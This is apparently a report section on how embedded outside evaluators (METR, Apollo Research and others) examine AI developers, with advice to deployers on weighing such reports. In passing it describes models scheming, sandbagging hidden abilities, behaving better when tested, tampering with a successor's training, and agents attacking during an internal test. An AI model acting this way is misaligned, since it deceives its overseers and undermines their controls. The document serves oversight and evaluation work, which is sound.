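| Evaluators | METR, SecureBio and Accenture; early talks with others, including Hugging Face | Four organisations, including Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR |
| Access | "Employee-like" for METR | Scoped rules of access for Apollo |
| Scope | Risk assessments | For Apollo: training, evaluations and internal use, over four months |
| Publication | METR will publish its results | Apollo will publish reports and can describe the conditions and limits of its work |

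Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety evidence because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see that evidence and publish reasoned conclusions, and says they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. At the time of the announcement, METR was nine weeks into its eleven-week assessment, which had limits on access to internal systems and unreleased models. "Employee-like" access may therefore be more limited than the term suggests, so a deployer should look for a list of what the evaluators could access.

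Apollo Research tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's agreements and considers the partners credible, but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

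Evaluators also get their tools from the developers. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it accepts free use of their models. At OpenAI, the investigators could finish in six days only because the company raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million and gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that had been blocking their work. A developer could slow an investigation considerably by leaving the usual limits in place.

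### Apollo's case for embedding

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late and too narrow. First, a model can do serious harm inside the company before release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend as much on the company's controls as on the model, and testing the model alone can't show whether the company monitors every internal use. Third, a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than elsewhere.

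The Hugging Face attack is a strong example of the timing problem, because the agents attacked during an internal test and the main model was not a product outsiders could have examined. The attack doesn't show that an embedded evaluator would have caught it, because OpenAI's own staff already had more access than any evaluator is likely to get, yet the agents were active on the message board for days.

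Apollo proposes that evaluators test specific claims by the developer, instead of looking around for anything worrying. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that align or control it or its successors. The same four claims define the areas of the OpenAI pilot:

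| The developer's claim | What an evaluator would need to examine |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | The scoring rules, and samples of behaviour from throughout training |
| Strong tests found no tendency towards it | The tests, the failures, and the chance to run new ones |
| No model attempted it during internal use | Logs of internal use, and proof that the logs are complete |
| Staff would detect subversive reasoning | The monitoring software, tested with planted examples |

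This design suits deployers because each claim can turn out to be false, and the evaluator can report which ones they confirmed, refuted or could not test. The claim about internal use is the hardest to confirm because a single missed attempt would refute it, and METR's investigation showed how much work it takes to establish that one week of logs from one message board is nearly complete.

Apollo Research has an interest in this argument, since it joined OpenAI's pilot about seven weeks after making it. But in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo also warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack the access or resources they need, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

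### The case against relying on them

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, states a basic objection in its title and asks how to ensure that access produces useful results. Earlier experiments support the distinction between access and evidence. The auditors in the sandbagging game had the models' weights from the start, yet at first they misjudged four of the five models. Evaluators inside a company could similarly spend months with its files without running any test whose result might have counted against the company. Even if they find persuasive evidence, the public won't see it if the developer redacts it.

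No one can collect this evidence without access, but access is only a first step. A deployer should give an embedded evaluator credit only for the tests it ran.

A second worry is that evaluators will lose their independence. This can happen even if they are unpaid, because access is voluntary and developers may not invite them back. METR's investigators acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been different without that concern.

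However, at least one developer has tolerated public criticism from an evaluator, METR, and invited it back. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations. METR criticised Anthropic's February report in May, and Anthropic gave it deeper access in August. But this record doesn't show whether evaluators softened or left out other criticism, and a developer under more commercial pressure might be less tolerant. Air-crash investigators in many countries don't depend on an airline's invitation because they have legal powers.

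Embedded evaluators may also displace outside ones. The OpenAI investigation had three people, the Anthropic assessment about two and a half, and Apollo's pilot has six. These small groups concentrate on catastrophic risks and are unlikely to discover that a model gives worse advice to patients who write in dialect. Outside researchers found such problems using ordinary query access. If a developer treats its embedded evaluators as a reason to suspend outside testers or refuse them better tools, deployers could know less about the failures that affect them most.

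Hosting six evaluators in its offices doesn't stop a developer from also letting the several hundred people who want to test through the API do so. It is too early to know what developers will do, because the OpenAI agreements are less than three weeks old.

### Three proposals for minimum conditions

The three main proposals for what an outside assessment should require address different weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues grade an audit by how much dishonesty it could withstand. Charnock and colleagues grade what an evaluator can see and do, and treat the time allowed as a separate part of access. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, focuses mostly on whether evaluators are free to report what they find. Its AEF-1 standard sets minimum levels of access, independence and transparency for outside evaluations. In September it published an open letter on embedded work,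 with more than 100 signatories.

In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Developers should not own or govern them, give them other significant business, or make any reward depend on their findings. A company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms.

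| Proposal | What it requires | What an auditor can then conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage, levels 1 and 2 | Weeks to months; API access and some documents, with log samples and interviews at level 2 | The developer's claims look sound, if it is not deliberately deceiving the auditor |
| Brundage, levels 3 and 4 | Years of continuous monitoring, down to the hardware at level 4 | The claims should hold even if the developer tries to deceive |
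| Charnock, level 1 | Black-box access, minimal information | The model has a dangerous ability, if a test reveals one |
| Charnock, level 2 | Grey-box access, substantial information | The model probably lacks the ability, if it still fails after training on the task |
| Charnock, level 3 | White-box access, comprehensive information | The same, with evidence from inside the model |
| AEF-1 and the open letter | Minimum access, independence and transparency | Nothing about the model by themselves, but readers can judge how freely the evaluator worked |

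The conclusions listed beside Charnock's levels follow from the sandbagging experiments, in which training on a single correct answer restored abilities that models had hidden. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning as grey-box access, so an evaluator at level 1 could not do this training. A low score at that level is therefore still weak evidence that a model is harmless.

METR's work doesn't exactly match any of these levels. The OpenAI investigation used log samples and interviews, as a level 2 audit does, but it lasted six days and relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had not redacted the transcripts. The Anthropic assessment had enough time and internal data for level 2, but it covered only two questions, the pace of progress and AI's part in it. Neither supports a general claim that the company is safe, and METR did not make one. On Charnock's scale, METR's access to the main model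 in the OpenAI investigation was below level 1 because METR could not query it. METR still had far more information about that model's behaviour than most evaluators with white-box access get.

Full editorial control is the hardest requirement to reconcile with current practice. OpenAI did not write METR's conclusions, but it could remove non-public information, and the investigators changed some structure, emphasis and tone in response to its comments. Read strictly, this fails the requirement, though evaluators could be said to keep control as long as they can disclose every important cut. Developers are unlikely to give up the right to protect their trade secrets, so insisting on the right to disclose cuts is probably more useful than insisting on no cuts.

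### Reading an insider's report as a deployer

A hospital will probably meet these reports second-hand, when a vendor says that independent experts have examined the developer. It should ask for the report and look for five things before giving it any weight:

- Scope. Which questions could the evaluators answer, who chose them, and which dates did they cover? If safeguards were out of scope, the absence of criticism of them means nothing.
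- Access. Could the evaluators query the model and choose their own records, or did they see only what the staff gave them? Did they use the developer's own model to analyse the evidence?
- Redactions. Who could remove material, and could the evaluators say that it had happened? The most useful reports state which conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't see.
- Money. Did anyone pay the evaluators, give them free credit, or buy other services from them? A hospital could ask, for example, whether a consulting firm that evaluates a developer also earns money by installing that developer's models for clients.
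- Date and version. METR's agreement that the risks were low applies to Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and METR published it on 5 November. A hospital that signs a contract in December may be buying a model that the review did not cover.

Suppose the hospital's tool runs on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack covers that model, and its findings give the hospital a good reason not to let the tool run commands or communicate with other agents. They don't show how often the tool marks an urgent message as routine, so the hospital still has to measure that on its own patients' messages.
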